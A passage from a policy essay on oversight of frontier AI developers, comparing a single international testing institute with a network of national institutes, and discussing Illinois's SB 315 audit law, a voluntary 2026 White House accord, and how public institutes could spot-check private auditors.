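All testing would depend on one institution and its host country. If the institution lost access to a developer's models, no other tester would have a separate access agreement. A mistake in its methods could go unnoticed because no independent institute would run the same tests. Governments would have to negotiate its powers, and the countries where most developers are based would have strong influence. Members that closed their own institutes to pay for the shared one would lose the people who could question its reports.

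A network with one recognised test per version would also avoid most repeated requests. The better arrangement is probably a small central office, like the EDQM, that handles access, protocols and comparison tests, with a few secure sites run by national institutes. Governments could expand the office's role later, which would be easier than dividing up an agency that had failed.

### Private auditors in Illinois and Washington

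The United States is moving towards private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so.

The law addresses some of the usual concerns about auditors. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the company, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must also hand over all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

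However, the state may never see the full findings, because no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit also concerns compliance, so an auditor could apparently complete it without testing a model. A medicines authority that relied on such an audit would know that a factory had followed its procedures, but would have no independent test results for the tablets.

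The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it. It calls for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to review the reports. Trump called it "morally binding", while the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

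The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The case for private auditors is stronger than these two examples suggest. They can examine a whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally, whereas a test campaign covers one model. They can also grow with demand, without waiting for ten governments to approve a budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust a report. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper says the upper two levels are not yet feasible. It recommends the lowest level, which corresponds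 to the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

The main worry is that companies will choose lenient auditors, much as a vaccine manufacturer might favour a less strict laboratory. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard contracts, waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation under government-approved standards.

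Public institutes could do part of that job by setting comparison tests for private firms and repeating some of their work on the same model version. In the invented example, private auditors might run all 72 campaigns. Even if developers admitted only two public institutes, those two could repeat 18 of them. If the institutes chose the 18 themselves and announced them only after the auditors had finished, each campaign would have a one-in-four chance of being checked.
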